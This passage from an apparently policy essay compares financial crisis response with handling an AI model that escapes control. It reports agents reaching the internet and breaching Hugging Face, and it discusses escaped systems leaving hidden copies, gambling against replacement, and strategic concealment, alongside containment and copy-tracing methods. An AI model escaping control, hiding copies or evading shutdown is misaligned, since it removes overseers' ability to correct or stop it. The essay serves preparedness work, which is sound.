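The invented figures illustrate two doubts that Gruetzemacher raises himself. Leaders might not order a shutdown that would itself cause a catastrophe, and an AI system that expects to be replaced may gamble. He thinks better reserves of food, medicine and power would make the threat of a shutdown more credible, but they would do little to keep such a system from gambling.

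There are other reasons to doubt that containment would work as a deterrent. An accident involving many agents has no planner to deter. A contained system might have left hidden copies to restart later, in which case containment would only delay it. And while investors needed to know how much money Paulson had, a detailed account of containment methods could help a hostile system prepare for them. Gruetzemacher supports the deterrence claim with reasoning, not experiments. Containment is worth building because it limits damage, but governments should not rely on it as a deterrent.

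### Where money still works

If AI agents or a false rumour set off a bank run, central bank loans and deposit guarantees would work much as they did in 2023. Loans and guarantees could also limit the harm from a payment outage. Shops sold goods on credit during the 1933 bank holiday, and a government could encourage shops to do the same by promising to cover unpaid bills. If shops sold $2 billion of food a day on credit and 3 percent of it was never paid for, covering three days of losses would cost $180 million.

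Compensation can make a shutdown bearable too. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a company with duties to its shareholders cannot bear the cost of stopping alone. OpenAI did voluntarily pause training of its latest models in September 2026, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). But a company that pauses training can keep selling its existing models, whereas one that withdraws a service loses income immediately.

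A government could also pay hospitals for extra staff while their AI tools were off. This would shift the cost of the shutdown without reducing it, and it would help only if the hospitals could find the staff. Businesses would have less reason to keep backups if the government covered all their losses, so it should probably cover only part of most losses.

### The first 72 hours of an escaped model

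The Hugging Face breach gives some idea of how quickly companies respond today.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened | Days after the agents got online |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents reach the public internet | 0 |
| 11–13 | They break into Hugging Face's systems | 3–5 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses a breach | 8 |
| 19 | A monitoring alert reaches OpenAI | 11 |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | 12 |
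| 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 13 |
| 23 | Staff report that the internal research models involved are shut down | 15 |
| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version | 21 |

OpenAI had also received an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to a test and decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A model running on someone else's computers would be harder to deal with. Suppose that on a Friday evening a cloud company's fraud team finds 40 servers, rented with a stolen card, running a large AI model that nobody recognises.

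On Friday night, the 2008 method would supply an overnight call among a few senior officials, like the one about Bear Stearns. Everyone on that call knew which firm was in trouble, but here officials would need developers to compare the files with their own unreleased models to find out whose model it is. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was as a worried customer asking whether its own data was affected, and it took three more days to find that its agents were involved. At that pace, officials could still be looking for the developer on Monday. The developer also may not be the first to call, since the FBI reportedly heard about the Hugging Face breach before OpenAI noticed its agents' part in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

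Developers could give a trusted body digital fingerprints of their unreleased models in advance. A simple fingerprint would identify an exact copy but miss an altered one.

**Should the company cut off the servers on Saturday morning?** The Fed's loan kept Bear Stearns open until the weekend, when markets were closed. Cloud servers run all weekend, so delay would help the model. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which an escaped system is capable but still depends on a few identifiable computers. This window is a strong reason to disconnect the 40 servers immediately. But investigators would want to save the servers' contents first, because the data might show where other copies had gone.

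A promise to cover the cloud company's losses from a false alarm would help, but the government would also need an established procedure for giving the order. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. One of them, Ted Lieu, also wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, MeriTalk reports. That process would have to include cloud companies, because developers could not shut down these servers with their own switches.

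On Saturday afternoon, officials would need to find the other copies of the model. They could call the largest cloud companies together, as the Treasury did with nine banks, and give them all the same description of it, but they could not bring every small provider and private owner into the meeting. Suppose the companies at the meeting run 70 percent of the servers that might hold a copy. If five more copies are on random servers, the chance that these companies run all five servers is about 17 percent (0.7⁵).

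In 2008, officials tried to have a plan ready on Sunday, before Asian markets opened. In an AI emergency, they could use the same deadline to promise that bank deposits were safe, but they could not honestly promise that the model was contained. It would be more useful to tell other companies what to look for and whom to call.

They would also have to decide whether this was an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs on a scale and puts evidence of strategic concealment at level 4, one step below a fundamental loss of control. On such a scale, a hidden model could rank high before it had done much visible damage.

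In a bank run, officials can judge whether the emergency is ending by watching withdrawals slow down. With an escaped model, a quiet day would be weak evidence that the emergency was over. OpenAI found another version on 29 July, six days after staff reported the shutdown.

Officials could at least use biologists' method for counting fish to estimate how many copies they had missed. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds eight copies and the other finds six, including five that the first team also found. The estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 5, or 9.6, and the teams have found nine different copies, so perhaps one is missing. If both teams had found only three of the same copies, the estimate would be 16 and they would have found 11, leaving five missing. The estimate is too low if some copies are much better hidden than others.

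### Missiles, pandemics and cyberattacks

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is a better model for a confrontation between governments. President John F. Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days and incomplete information. They chose a naval blockade over bombing or invasion, and the blockade left time to negotiate.

Leaders in Washington and Beijing might face similar pressure if they suddenly decided that both countries had to slow AI development. A full treaty would take too long, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. The two governments would probably have to start with a rough interim deal and check it with the satellites, spies and inspectors they already had. The comparison fits the escaped model poorly because the Soviet leader could order his missiles home, while there may be nobody who can recall a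 model once it has been copied.

Pandemic planning is a better guide to handling spread than financial crisis response. An outbreak shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, the same kind of threshold as in the copying example. Health officials also know how to trace contacts and act before most of the harm is visible. But an AI system might study the response and adapt to it, which a virus cannot do. Britain's influenza plans also show the danger of preparing for only one kind of outbreak.

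Cyber response is the closest match for the technical work, because its standard steps include detecting an intrusion, containing it, removing it and restoring systems. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that existing methods are not tailored to frontier AI, and calls for separate playbooks for developers, the organisations that use their models, and regulators. It also suggests exercises on problems such as model theft, and tools for returning a model to a known safe version. These measures would help engineers more than they would help a minister decide whether to suspend a service that millions of people use.

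Wasil and colleagues drew on pandemic planning, cybersecurity and counter-terrorism, and a combination seems better than any single template. Past financial crises are most useful as a guide to decisions at the top of government, such as who can give an order, who will pay and how to get private firms to cooperate.

### Which parts carry over

| Part of the financial response | Verdict | Reason or change needed |
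|---|---|---|
| Legal powers and plans prepared in advance | Carries over | The powers must reach cloud companies as well as developers |
| Exercises | Carries over | They reveal missing tools but cannot supply them |
| A small decision group | Carries over | It needs technical experts and the agencies its plan would affect |
| Political terms settled beforehand | Carries over | Developers could pay for the response, as banks did in 2023 |
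| Noticing the danger | With changes | Much of the evidence is in developers' logs |
| Finding out who is exposed | With changes | Officials need to trace copies and dependent services, not debts |
| Using private firms | With changes | The firm with the most knowledge may be under suspicion |
| Guarantees | With changes | They can cover the cost of a shutdown but cannot stop copying |
| Orderly closure | With changes | Another company may be unable to take over the service |
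| Pausing a whole system | With changes | Nobody has a reliable test for restarting it |
| Acting with other countries | With changes | Harm and incentives may differ, and one surviving copy may be enough |
| Emergency lending | Does not carry over | It works only on a shortage of cash, such as an AI-triggered bank run |
| New capital for failing firms | Does not carry over | It repairs a firm's finances, not a dangerous model |
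| Announcing overwhelming force | Does not carry over | It can calm the public but does not remove the threat |
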